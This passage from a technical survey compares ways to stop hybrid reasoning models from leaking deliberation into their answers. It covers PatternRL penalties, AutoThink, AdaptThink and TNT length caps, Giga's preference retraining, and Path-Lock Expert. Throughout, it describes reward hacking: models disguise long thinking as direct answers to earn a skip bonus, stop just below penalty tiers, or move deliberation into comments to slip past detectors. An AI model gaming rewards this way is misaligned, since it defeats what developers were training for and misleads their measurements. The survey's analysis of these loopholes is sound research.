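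The published results show no sign that the models replaced leakage with unsupported reasoning. Compared with correctness-only training, PatternRL reduced unsupported reasoning from 20.99% to 15.61% at 4B and from 17.25% to 12.05% at 8B. Contradictions rose slightly at 8B, from 9.91% to 10.85%, perhaps because the judge counts a contradiction inside leaked text only as leakage. None of the four rates would reveal a switch to neat, well-supported analysis that the user didn't need.

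PatternRM can't process images, so during training it also couldn't detect whether a response to a question about a photograph supported its conclusion with an invented detail. The final evaluation could catch some of these cases because its judge had access to the image.

### Flat and graded penalties

PatternRL deducts the same 0.05 for a single "let me check" as for a page of abandoned calculations. After the first leak, further deliberation in the response adds no penalty unless it triggers another fault. A model that can't easily avoid the first leak therefore has no direct incentive to limit the rest. This wouldn't show up in the leakage rate, which also counts responses rather than the amount of leaked text.

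A tiered penalty penalises longer leaks more, but it increases only at the tier boundaries. In Mellum2, adding a reflection word to a correct response doesn't lower the reward if the response stays in the same tier, so a model could learn to stop just short of the next tier. More tiers or a smooth curve would reduce this problem.

ARLCP's tiers can reward an extra "wait". When a response passes 40 reflection words, ARLCP moves 0.05 of the weight from length to reflection words. If a response is long for its group but has relatively few reflection words, $f(L)$ might be 0.7 and $f(R)$ 0.3. That response earns 0.88 with 40 reflection words and about 0.90 with 41. A model may never learn to exploit such a narrow loophole, but a formula that never rewards an additional reflection word would be safer.

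A penalty on the number of reflection words encourages shorter answers, which may leave out useful explanation. If the penalty used their rate per 1,000 characters instead, a model could lower the penalty by adding filler.

Grading the penalty may matter less than these details suggest. When Yu, Gao and colleagues replaced ARLCP's changing weights with fixed weights of 0.1 for both reflection words and length, the 1.5B model gained 5.5 points of accuracy instead of 5.8, and its responses became 47.5% shorter instead of 53.1%. The fixed version still compared each response with the others, so it was not a flat penalty like PatternRL's. The maximum size of the penalty had a clearer effect. In shorter runs, raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the cut in length from 21.7% to 30.7% but reduced the accuracy gain from 3.58 points to 2.26.

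A penalty can also depend on how hard the question is. *Just Enough Thinking* describes a length penalty that is stronger on prompts the model usually solves and weaker on those it usually fails. Yu, Gao and colleagues describe ARLCP's tiers as levels of difficulty and intend to permit more reasoning on complex problems, but the weight on reflection words is highest for the responses that contain the most of them. The tier also depends on the individual response, so a rambling answer to an easy question would make the question count as hard.

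For leakage, the approach in *Just Enough Thinking* seems more promising. A model's success rate on a question comes from the verifier and doesn't depend on how the model words its answer. A penalty that is strong on easy questions and weak on hard ones would remove working the model doesn't need and leave room for working it does. Users would still see leaks in answers to hard questions, so the approach suits a developer who cares more about accuracy than about a uniform style.

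A hybrid reasoning model has one more way to escape a penalty that applies only in non-thinking mode, because the training software must identify each response's mode. Gan and colleagues showed that software relying on the response's first token can misclassify long reasoning as a direct answer. The opposite error would let a model avoid the penalty by opening its answer with a thinking marker. Reading the mode from the prompt prevents this, because the model can't change the prompt. The detector should then examine everything outside a genuine thinking section, including code comments and tool calls, or the model can move its deliberation there.

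## Capping the length of answers given without thinking

Unlike word-count and judge penalties, which depend on how an answer is worded, a length cap penalises any answer that is too long. Researchers developed such caps for hybrid reasoning models that choose whether to think before answering, because the usual way of training these models encourages them to put their thinking in the final answer instead.

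To save tokens on easy questions, developers give a correct answer a higher reward if the model skipped thinking. The training software usually uses the first token to determine whether it did, so a model can start with the closing think tag, reason for thousands of tokens in its answer and still get the higher reward. Gan and colleagues treat this as reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage.

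Disguised thinking is an extreme form of reasoning leakage, but its cause differs slightly from the one Zhu and colleagues studied. Their models could reason only in the answer, whereas models that disguise their thinking have a thinking section but are rewarded for leaving it empty.

### AutoThink and the bonus for skipping

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, describe a training method called AutoThink. The prompt opens a thinking section and puts an ellipsis in it. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 respond to this by sometimes thinking at length and sometimes closing the section at once. Before training, how often they skipped thinking had nothing to do with how hard the question was. AutoThink uses GRPO to teach them when to skip, with these basic rewards:

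| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Without thinking | 2 | −1 |

With these rewards, a model that is right with probability $p$ when it thinks and $q$ when it doesn't gets average rewards of $p$ and $2q-(1-q)=3q-1$, respectively. Skipping thinking gives a higher average reward when $q>(1+p)/3$. A model that is 90% accurate with thinking would therefore get more reward by skipping it, even if its accuracy fell to 64%.

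Disguised thinking should be about as accurate as open thinking, so $q$ is roughly equal to $p$. Disguising the thinking therefore increases the expected reward on any question the model gets right more than half the time. On harder questions, the −1 for a wrong answer outweighs the bonus.

AutoThink's first training stage removes some of that protection. To stop the model from settling into one mode, it lowers the rewards for whichever mode makes up more than half of a batch. If every response in a batch used thinking, a correct one would earn 0 and a wrong one −1. The same text with the closing tag moved to the front would earn 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, so disguising thinking as an answer would never lower the reward and would often raise it.

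Gan and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model from this first stage on AIME 2024. Its "non-thinking" responses averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its thinking responses. The two groups may cover different questions, but a direct answer should need far fewer than 10,000 tokens.

After AutoThink's third and last stage, the average length of non-thinking responses had fallen to 4,537 tokens. That stage slightly lowers the reward for correct responses that are long for their question. A response one standard deviation longer than average loses about 0.05, compared with a bonus of 1 for skipping thinking.

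Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may move its reasoning past the closing tag, and their results suggest that it does. When they closed the thinking section in the prompt, the fully trained 1.5B model wrote 8,668 tokens per AIME 2024 problem, 9% fewer than the 9,514 it wrote when thinking was optional. They also print a non-thinking response to a problem about rotating a point in the complex plane. It begins "Okay, so I need to find the point w", is 1,013 tokens long and is correct. A direct answer without AutoThink took 308 tokens and was wrong.

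### Why one limit doesn't fit every question

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, use a much smaller default bonus of 0.05 for skipping thinking. The original model almost never skips it, so they force half of the training responses to start with the closing tag. Training then favours skipping on questions where it lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points. This rule is sensible when the model answers directly, but moving the reasoning into the answer lowers accuracy little or not at all, so even a small bonus rewards it.

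According to Gan and colleagues, AdaptThink tries to keep reasoning out of non-thinking responses by giving them a lower token limit than thinking ones. They argue that this can't work because the limit is the same for every question. A model could reason about 1 + 1 at length and still use fewer tokens than a direct solution to a competition problem. A low limit would reject nearly every direct answer to hard questions, and a high one would allow nearly all the disguised thinking on easy questions.

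AdaptThink reports that, before training, the 7B model used an average of 682 tokens on GSM8K's school-level problems with thinking on, counting both the thinking section and the answer. With thinking off, it used 1,929 tokens on AIME 2024's competition problems. A limit of 1,000 tokens would therefore accept a typical response with full thinking to a school problem but reject a typical direct answer to a competition problem.

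Zhang and colleagues checked for disguised thinking by searching for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". These words appeared in 7.9% of the trained 1.5B model's non-thinking answers and 4.2% of the 7B model's, and Zhang and colleagues suggested giving such answers no reward. But most of their test questions came from GSM8K, whose questions seldom need long reasoning. Gan and colleagues found that the 1.5B model's non-thinking answers averaged 4,076 tokens on AIME 2024.

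### A separate cap for each question

In January 2026, Gan and colleagues published Thinking-Based Non-Thinking (TNT), a method that uses the model's own thinking responses to estimate how long a direct answer should be. They assume that the solution a model writes after its thinking section contains no further deliberation, so a direct answer to the same question should be about as long as that solution.

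For each training question, the method works as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses using AutoThink's ellipsis prompt.
2. Sort the responses into thinking and non-thinking ones by their first token.
3. In each thinking response, count the tokens after the closing tag.
4. Average these counts and double the result to get the cap. If no response used thinking, set the cap at 1,000 tokens.
5. Score every response and update the model with GRPO.

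If the $n$ thinking responses have solutions of $h_1,\dots,h_n$ tokens, the cap is

$$L = 2\times\frac{h_1+\dots+h_n}{n}$$

The doubling leaves room for ordinary variation. Without it, a direct answer one token longer than the average solution would count as disguised thinking.

| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Without thinking, within the cap | 2 | −1 |
| Without thinking, above the cap | −2 | −2 |

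Suppose a model answers a question five times. Three responses use thinking, and their solutions are 300, 400 and 500 tokens long. The average is 400, so the cap is 800. The other two responses skip thinking. One is 700 tokens long and gets a reward of 2 if it is correct or −1 if it is wrong. The other is 900 tokens long, which is over the cap, so it gets −2 either way.

If all five answers are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 2 and −2, with a mean of 0.6. The 900-token response earns the −2, which is 2.6 below the mean, so training makes it less likely. Without the cap it would have earned 2, which is 0.6 above the new mean of 1.4, so training would have reinforced it.

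The reward of −2 is lower than any reward for a thinking response, so a model that needs more tokens than the cap allows always scores higher by thinking openly. The models penalised in Mellum2 and PatternRL don't have this option, because they are answering without a thinking section.

The default cap brings back the problem of a single limit. It applies when every sampled response skips thinking, which will mostly happen on easy questions. If a clear answer takes 150 tokens, a cap of 1,000 leaves room for 850 tokens of deliberation. The default will apply more often as a model gets better at skipping thinking on easy questions.

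### Accuracy, tokens and disguised thinking

Gan and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after training with TNT. DeepScaleR is a version of the first model that had already been trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | DeepSeek distilled, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
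| AIME 2024 | 28.6% → 37.7% | 41.9% → 39.6% | 57.6% → 57.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6% → 26.1% | 30.6% → 30.2% | 38.4% → 41.7% |
| Minerva | 26.2% → 28.7% | 28.4% → 31.8% | 38.0% → 36.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 62.1% → 65.9% | 71.4% → 72.7% | 81.7% → 83.9% |
| Olympiad | 43.6% → 46.4% | 42.9% → 43.1% | 49.5% → 51.1% |
| Average accuracy | 37.0% → 41.0% | 43.0% → 43.5% | 53.0% → 54.2% |
| Average tokens | 12,736 → 5,893 | 6,612 → 3,908 | 9,833 → 4,760 |

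The models used 41–54% fewer tokens and were slightly more accurate on average. Much of the accuracy gain probably comes from reinforcement learning in general. AutoThink's last stage brought the first model to 40.0% accuracy with 6,352 tokens, so TNT has only a small advantage over it. The nine-point gain on AIME 2024 may also overstate the improvement, since Gan and colleagues chose the checkpoint partly for its performance and AIME 2024 was the only test set they tracked during training.

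Most of the token savings on hard questions came from shorter thinking, which the cap doesn't limit. The first model skipped thinking in only 1.7% of its AIME 2024 responses, yet the average length of those responses fell from 16,865 tokens to 8,537. The cap may have helped indirectly, because in a run without it, AIME 2024 responses showed no lasting reduction in length.

Gan and colleagues measured disguised thinking as the share of non-thinking responses that contained words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Double-Check". For the first model this share was below 10% on all five benchmarks. It was higher for AdaptThink and highest for AutoThink. The only method with a lower share, Thinkless, first fine-tunes the model on about two million examples.

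They also trained a model with the same rewards but no cap, and averaged the share of disguised responses over Minerva, AMC 2023 and Olympiad:

| | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.9% | 17.9% | 94.2% |
| With TNT's cap | 0% | 7.2% | 5.1% |

This comparison is the best evidence that the cap works, because the two runs differ only in how they treat long non-thinking responses. It also shows that disguised thinking can develop late in training, since the runs differed little at step 100.

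The share of disguised responses is measured with a word list, so it has the usual weaknesses of that method. But TNT's reward depends on length, so training never directly encouraged the model to avoid the listed words. The count is therefore a fairer test here than it would be for a model penalised for using them. Gan and colleagues left AIME out of the comparison above because the model so rarely skipped thinking there that the results mean little.

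### When the solutions leak too

How well TNT's cap works depends on the solutions used to set it. Gan and colleagues argue that these solutions contain no deliberation because reasoning models have learned from large datasets to keep it in the thinking section. They don't test this, but Zhang and colleagues report a relevant check in AdaptThink. They took the questions on which their trained models skipped thinking and searched three kinds of text for reflection words.

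| Text | 1.5B: share with reflection words | 1.5B: average tokens | 7B: share with reflection words | 7B: average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's solutions after thinking | 9.5% | 1,799 | 0.7% | 321 |
| Original model's non-thinking answers | 8.2% | 665 | 0.9% | 341 |
| AdaptThink's non-thinking answers | 7.9% | 826 | 4.2% | 426 |

The assumption holds up well for the 7B model, whose solutions after thinking were almost free of reflection words and about as long as its direct answers. It looks doubtful for the 1.5B model, which Gan and colleagues used for most of their experiments. That model's solutions after thinking had reflection words slightly more often than its direct answers and were 2.7 times as long. Doubling the average length of these solutions would give a cap of about 3,600 tokens, more than five times the length of a typical direct answer. The difference between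 the models fits Wang and colleagues' PatternEval results, in which the smallest Qwen3.5 models leaked most often after thinking.

A few very long solutions could account for much of that average, and TNT sets a separate cap for each question, so some caps would be tighter. After training with TNT, the same 1.5B model's non-thinking answers averaged only 837 tokens, so loose caps evidently didn't lead to much disguised thinking in that experiment.

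A single solution with leaked reasoning can still change the outcome for a question. In the earlier example, suppose the longest solution contains many second thoughts and is 1,400 tokens long instead of 500. The average rises to 700 and the cap to 1,400. The 900-token response, if correct, now earns 2 instead of −2, even if half of it is deliberation.

TNT doesn't penalise leaked reasoning in those solutions, because a correct thinking response earns a reward of 1 whatever follows the closing think tag. It doesn't directly reward the model for padding them either. A longer solution may raise the rewards of the non-thinking responses in its group, but this raises the group's mean and so lowers the advantage of the thinking response that contains it. A more plausible risk is that loose caps could reinforce leakage in non-thinking answers and the leakage then spreads to the solutions, since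 both follow a closing think tag and come from the same weights. That would loosen the caps further. No one seems to have tested whether this happens.

Using the median instead of the mean would make the cap less sensitive to one bad solution. In the example, the median is 400 tokens with or without the leak, so the cap stays at 800. If most solutions leak, the developer could have a judge remove the leaking ones before calculating the cap.

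Unfinished responses can cause the opposite error. Some thinking responses run out of tokens before they reach a solution, but TNT's formula assumes that every thinking response has a closing tag. If the software counted an unfinished response as a solution of zero tokens, adding one to the original example would lower the average to 300 and the cap to 600. The honest 700-token answer would then receive −2. Leaving unfinished responses out of the average would be safer.

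### Long explanations and short leaks

Even an accurate cap measures only length. With a cap of 800 tokens, four correct non-thinking answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Tokens | Leaks? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished solution | 400 | No | 2 |
| The same solution with a false start and "wait, let me check" | 480 | Yes | 2 |
| Detailed explanation for a beginner | 900 | No | −2 |
| Disguised thinking | 3,000 | Yes | −2 |

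The second and third rewards are wrong if the goal is to remove leakage. The cap is twice the length of a typical solution, so a model can double the length of a typical answer with deliberation and lose no reward. The leaked reply about the £240 coat would probably exceed its cap, but only because a clean answer to that question is so short. The same false starts in a 400-token answer would fit within the cap. A cap is therefore better at preventing large amounts of disguised thinking than at cleaning up an answer's style. A developer who wants both could add a small judge penalty for answers within the cap.

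The penalty for long explanations matters less when the model has the option to think. TNT doesn't limit the answer that follows a thinking section, so the model can still give a beginner a 900-token explanation if it thinks first, though this uses some extra tokens and earns a reward of 1 instead of 2.

If the user has switched thinking off, the model can't put its working in a thinking section. The developer could still set a cap by sampling responses with thinking on during training, though this would take a lot of compute. But if a question needs more working than the cap allows, an answer with the full working would earn −2 even if it were correct, and a short wrong guess would earn −1, so training would favour the guess.

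## Removing leakage without a reward penalty

A developer who runs someone else's finished model usually can't repeat its reinforcement learning with a penalty added. Giga had this problem in 2026, when it moved some of its customer-service assistants to GLM-5.2. With thinking off, the model leaked reasoning in about 1% of conversations, compared with about 0.03% when the same assistants ran on GPT-5.2. The leaks were concentrated at certain points. When Giga replayed one logged turn 40 times, the model leaked in 26 of them.

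Giga's September 2026 account is a company's report on its own product, and nobody else has checked the figures. But it covers several remedies tried on one model in daily use, including ones that failed.

### Prompts, fixed thoughts and filters

The leaks occurred where the model had to make a decision while writing its reply, such as whether to transfer a customer to a person. Giga first changed the prompt to specify what the model should say at these points. Leaks fell from 21% to zero over 96 replays where the model offered a transfer, and from 41% to zero over 32 replays where it carried one out. Telling the model never to narrate its reasoning made little difference. Showing it a wrong reply beside a right one helped much more.

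Some changes seemed to make leakage worse. When Giga gave the rule the heading "Everything you write goes to the user", leaks rose from 3 to 10 in 96 replays. When Giga copied the rule's examples of wrong replies from real leaks, the model sometimes repeated a wrong example to the customer before giving the right reply. The numbers are small, so these increases could be chance.

Together, the prompt changes cut the share of simulated conversations with a leak from 2.8% to 0.9%, and no later version of the prompt did better. One leak that occurred in all 165 replays disappeared once Giga scripted the reply, but the model then began to leak at a nearby point in the conversation. The scripts evidently changed what the model wrote at particular points without changing its general tendency to reason aloud.

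Turning thinking on removed every leak in Giga's replays. But it added one to four seconds before the first word of a reply on turns that required a decision, which was too slow for assistants that have to answer in real time. According to *Thinking Mode*, a guide from GLM's developer, Z.ai, developers can turn thinking on or off for each request. A developer could turn it on only for difficult turns, if its software could identify them in advance. Giga doesn't report trying this. Thinking can't be turned off in the newer GLM-5.3, according to the guide, so upgrading would bring the delay back on every turn.

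Giga put a ready-made sentence, the fixed thought, in the think block, which added no delay. The technique comes from *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), which used it to save tokens. The fixed thought stopped leaks that seemed habitual, such as narration in Spanish conversations (from 2 of 5 replies to none), but some leaks remained on the voicemail task, which required reasoning. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models told they had finished thinking often resumed reasoning on hard problems.

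A text filter can remove leaks after the model has written them. Giga considered searching each reply for openings such as "The user is asking" and deleting those sentences. The filter would catch obvious cases but miss subtler ones, and it would delete a bad sentence without supplying the one the customer needed. A filter also slows down replies that appear word by word, because it has to check each sentence before showing it.

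### Building pairs that isolate the leak

Giga finally retrained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. One response in each pair is chosen and the other is rejected, and training makes the model favour the chosen one. Here is an invented pair, for a customer who wants to return a coat without a receipt:

| | Reply |
|---|---|
| Rejected | The customer has no receipt. The policy allows store credit but not a refund, so I should offer that. We can give you store credit for the coat. |
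| Chosen | We can give you store credit for the coat. |

The second reply is the same as the first except that the leak is removed, so the pair doesn't train the model to change its tone or its decision about the refund.

Giga built its pairs from synthetic conversations. These followed real ones turn by turn, with the same system prompts and tool calls, but with invented customers and details. For points where the model tended to leak, the process was roughly as follows:

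1. Sample eight replies with thinking off and five with thinking on.
2. Label each reply for leaks. Text patterns catch the obvious ones and a judge looks for the rest. The judge must quote the leaked words, and Giga discards the label if the quote doesn't appear in the reply.
3. Decide which action is correct, such as a particular tool call. If at least 60% of the clean replies written with thinking off take the same action, use that one. Otherwise, use the majority action from the replies written with thinking on.
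4. Pair a leaking reply with a clean one that takes the correct action.
5. If all eight replies leaked, sample eight more. If there is still no suitable reply, take one written with thinking on and remove its thinking section.

Without the rule about actions, the rejected reply could transfer the customer when the chosen one didn't, and the model might learn to stop making transfers.

On ordinary turns, where the model hadn't leaked, Giga made a rejected reply by pasting a thinking section in front of a clean reply. This method produced 1,547 of the rejected replies, including some for leak-prone turns. Another 1,504 were real leaks, and 437 were clean replies with an opening line taken from a leak elsewhere.

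The leak isn't always the only difference between the two replies in a pair, although Giga writes that it is. The chosen reply is often a separate sample that takes the same action in different words. In 5% of pairs the rejected reply wasn't the longer one, which would be impossible if every rejected reply were the chosen reply plus a leak.

Giga decided against the simpler method of fine-tuning on clean conversations alone. The model already gave clean replies a high probability, so raising that probability slightly would do little to make a particular leak less likely. Fine-tuning would also pull the model towards the tone, reply length and tool habits of the clean examples, which was a serious risk for a dozen assistants with different prompts. These arguments are reasonable, but Giga didn't test them by training a model that way.

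### The loss and its two corrections

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. In the standard form that *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026) sets out for teaching a model to skip unnecessary reasoning, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

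$y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. For a given prompt, $p$ is the probability the current model gives a response, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the frozen copy gives it. $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which Giga set to 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the original.

At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. By the end of Giga's training, the log-probability of the chosen responses had changed by less than 1 nat, while that of the rejected responses had fallen by about 87 nats. This makes the bracket about 87 and the loss about 0.0002.

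The loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. If the chosen response had fallen by 50 nats and the rejected one by 137, the loss would be the same, but the model would almost never write the chosen response. *ChainPrune* (2026) notes that DPO often moves both probabilities in the same direction. If both fell in a model that serves customers, there is a risk that its behaviour could change on turns unrelated to leaks.

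Giga's first correction was to add the negative log-probability of the chosen response to the loss, with equal weight, so that making the chosen response less likely raises the loss. This extra term is ordinary fine-tuning on clean replies, which Giga had rejected as a solution on its own. It carries less risk here because the model itself wrote the replies. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) lists the same combination among the variants that keep DPO from getting worse as training continues.

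The second correction deals with length. The rejected response was longer in 95% of the pairs, so the model could have reduced the loss by learning to prefer short replies. DPO is prone to this because its objective doesn't adjust for response length, as *SteadyThought* (2026) explains. Giga used a method from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that reduces the weight of any text beyond the length of the shorter response, and set that weight to one half.

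In the invented pair, the chosen reply has 9 words and the rejected one has 28, counting words instead of tokens. The first 9 words of the rejected reply get full weight and the other 19 get half. The leak comes first, so its opening words keep full weight, and about half of the discounted words belong to the clean reply that both sides share. The correction therefore weakens the preference for short replies without much weakening the signal against starting to narrate.

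### What preference training achieved

Giga trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on 3,526 pairs. One run used eight GPUs and cost about $500, excluding the cost of building the pairs, which Giga says took most of the engineering effort. Giga then ran the original and retrained models on the same 44,986 turns from 4,359 real conversations.

| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
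| Leaking replies | 111 | 0 |
| Same action as the reply sent in production | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Judged substantively worse than the production reply | 4.6% | 5.9% |

The original model leaked about once in 400 turns. If the turns were independent, finding no leaks in 44,986 turns from the trained model would suggest a true rate below about 1 in 15,000. But Giga looked for leaks with the same labeller it had used to build the training pairs, and a second judge reviewed only the replies that the labeller flagged. If training taught the model a form of leakage that the labeller misses, the count would still be zero.

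The rise from 4.6% to 5.9% means about 585 more replies were judged worse, or five for every leak removed. Giga doesn't find this surprising, because the judge marked nearly every change of action as worse for both models. The comparison also favours the original model, since it wrote the production replies. Still, the increase is too large to be due to chance. A blind, direct comparison of the two models' replies could show whether customers got worse service.

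Leakage also fell for ten invented businesses in industries and languages absent from the training data, which suggests that the model learned more than a list of scripted situations. Some leaks remained in the tests Giga had set aside before training, mainly English clauses in Spanish replies. Giga spotted no leaks in 1,098 simulated conversations, and the retrained model did no worse than the original. With thinking off, it scored 90.2% on following instructions, compared with 89.8% before retraining.

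### Separating the modes through training data

A company that trains its own hybrid reasoning model can try to separate the thinking and non-thinking modes during training. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, first published in October 2025, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind PatternEval) tested four changes to the fine-tuning data. The table shows how each change affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to MATH500 with thinking off.

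| Change | Tokens per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for the two modes (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
| Two direct answers per thinking response instead of roughly one (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Thinking responses first, then a mixture of both kinds (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |

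Adding more data shortened answers the most. Increasing the share of direct answers has the drawback of leaving fewer thinking examples in a dataset of fixed size. When direct answers outnumbered thinking responses four to one, accuracy on AIME 2024 with thinking on fell from 27.7% to 20.6%. Using different questions for the two modes hardly shortened the answers of a second model, Llama 3.1.

Two-phase training shortened answers further but often made them less accurate. With thinking off, it lowered MATH500 accuracy by 13 points at 20,000 examples and 19 points at 40,000, and the loss disappeared only at 140,000. Wang and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the long thinking responses in mixed training make it harder for the model to learn to answer briefly. If the model learned to reason first, the second phase could focus on teaching it when to do so.

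The final recipe combines two-phase training with 140,000 examples. Compared with mixed training on 80,000, it shortened the average non-thinking answer on MATH500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and cut the total number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with almost no change in accuracy. The larger dataset alone accounts for about 310 of the 500 tokens removed. Another evaluation of the same recipe found 1,535 reflection words, so that count is unstable.

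Under Wang and colleagues' recipe, non-thinking accuracy on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, fell from 81.0% to 60.6% as the average answer shrank from 2,014 tokens to 957. With thinking on, accuracy stayed at 84.7%. The non-thinking result contradicts their description of the recipe as maintaining accuracy in both modes. Much of the leaked text had probably been helping the model reach the right answer.

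SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) cites Wang and colleagues' evidence that mode separation depends on several interacting choices, and describes a way to avoid repeated training runs. The company trained one model to think and another to answer directly, then averaged their weights, with 80% from the thinking model. It fine-tuned the result on prompts that each had both kinds of response. This goes against Wang and colleagues' advice to use different questions for each kind, although they also reused questions in their final recipe to get more examples. A later round of reinforcement learning penalised malformed think tags. SK Telecom reports fewer formatting errors but doesn't measure leakage, so the model's non-thinking answers could still contain deliberation even when the tags are correct.

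A model that learns from data to keep its reasoning separate from its answers may lose that separation in further training. Qwen3's developers also taught reasoning first and added direct answers later, yet Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in non-thinking mode moved Qwen3 back towards thinking. A company that adds this kind of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning should measure leakage again at the end.

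### Path-Lock Expert

Wang and colleagues followed *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* with Path-Lock Expert in April 2026. They had concluded that better data wasn't enough, because the same weights still had to produce two opposite styles, so the new method gives each mode some weights of its own.

In each layer of a typical language model, a feed-forward network processes what the attention heads have gathered. Path-Lock Expert makes two copies of every feed-forward network, one for thinking and one for direct answers, and shares everything else. A control word in the prompt selects one copy for the whole response. During fine-tuning, a thinking example updates the thinking copy and the shared parts but not the direct-answer copy, so long thinking responses can affect direct answers only through shared parts such as attention.

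The training data were 27,000 thinking responses and 27,000 direct answers. A much larger Qwen3 model wrote the direct answers with thinking off, and the team kept only those that were correct, reasonably short and free of reflection words. The next table compares the earlier two-phase recipe with Path-Lock Expert, both starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and tested with thinking off.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer |
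|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.3% → 44.7% | 8,665 → 4,101 | 6.01 → 0.35 |
| MATH500 | 83.3% → 82.4% | 1,040 → 702 | 0.15 → 0.05 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 46.0% → 45.9% | 2,514 → 736 | 5.34 → 0.23 |
| MMLU-STEM | 86.7% → 86.6% | 264 → 180 | 0.06 → 0.02 |

Answers became shorter on every benchmark without much loss of accuracy. On AIME 2024 with thinking on, accuracy was 61.3%, against 60.0% for the two-phase recipe, but this gain is uncertain because the set has only 30 problems.

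The original Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has no thinking section, scored 63.3% on AIME 2024 by writing 9,932 tokens per answer. Path-Lock Expert's direct answers are far shorter but less accurate, so a user with a hard problem still needs thinking mode.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B look even better, with AIME 2024 accuracy rising from 3.3% to 26.0%, but the comparison is weaker. Wang and colleagues say that Path-Lock Expert and its baselines were trained on identical data, but the baseline's MATH500 accuracy and answer length match those of an earlier model in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* to two decimal places, so the baseline was probably that model, which was trained on different data.

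A cleaner test started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. The team trained one specialist model for each mode and compared them with a single Path-Lock model trained on the combined data. On MATH500, the direct-answer specialist scored 64.3% and the Path-Lock model scored 64.5%, both with 0.02 reflection words per answer, so Path-Lock kept the modes apart about as well as two separate models. Averaging the specialists' weights produced 2.12 reflection words per answer, so SK Telecom's fine-tuning after its merge was probably necessary.

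Some leakage remains, and the amount depends on the starting model. On AIME 2024, Path-Lock Expert left 0.02 reflection words per answer when it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.39 when it started from the hybrid Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shared attention preserves earlier reasoning behaviour. This is plausible because Zhu and colleagues traced the effect of the empty think block to attention heads, which Path-Lock Expert doesn't duplicate.

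Counting reflection words could also miss leaks here. On GPQA-Diamond, direct answers from the version built on Qwen2.5-7B contained no reflection words but averaged 3,857 tokens, compared with 775 for the original model. Answers that long may well contain deliberation that doesn't use those words.

Storing the second set of networks makes the model about 1.67 times as large, but the computation per token doesn't increase because only one copy runs at a time. The current software can't process thinking and non-thinking requests in the same batch, which could make a busy service less efficient. The method also requires custom software to run the altered model, as well as access to the weights.

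### Choosing between the methods

These results come from different models and tasks, and no one has compared all the methods on the same model. The table therefore shows what each method requires in practice but does not rank them.

| Method | Data needed | Compute | Delay for the user | Generality | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt changes | A script for each decision point | Very little | Very little | Mostly the scripted points | Some wordings may increase leaks |
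| Text filter | A list of patterns | Very little | Slight | Only phrasings that match | Can leave gaps in a reply |
| Fixed thought | None | Very little | None | Habitual leaks | None clear from small tests |
| Thinking turned on | None | More tokens per reply | 1–4 seconds on Giga's decision turns | No leaks in Giga's replays | Higher running costs |
| Preference pairs | 3,526 pairs | About $500 per run, plus building the pairs | None | New conversations and businesses, but tested on one model | More replies judged worse |
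| Data mixing and two phases | Up to 140,000 examples | Fine-tuning the model | None | Varies by model and dataset size | Large accuracy losses on some tests |
| Path-Lock Expert | 54,000 examples | Fine-tuning, plus 1.67 times the storage | None per token | Qwen and Llama models | Needs custom software |

A developer who can only access a model through a provider's interface can change the prompt, filter the replies or turn thinking on. If a few seconds' delay is acceptable, it makes sense to try turning thinking on first, because the model can still do the reasoning it needs.

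Preference training looks like the most practical way to remove leakage from a finished model when developers have access to the weights and need fast replies. It needs far fewer examples than the other two training methods, and it targets the leak directly. It suits customer service particularly well, because many leaks there only narrate a decision that the model could make silently. In competition mathematics, the leaked text often contains the calculation, and Giga didn't test whether its retrained model could still solve such problems with thinking off.

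## Checking what the penalty costs and where the reasoning goes

Any method that removes leaked reasoning may also remove working that the model needed. Wang and colleagues (PatternEval) checked for this problem in PatternRL, which slightly lowers the reward when a response contains leakage or any of three other faults. They tested the models without a thinking section on ten benchmarks covering mathematics, logic and document reading.

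### How much accuracy PatternRL gave back

| Average accuracy on ten benchmarks | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.83% | 76.71% |
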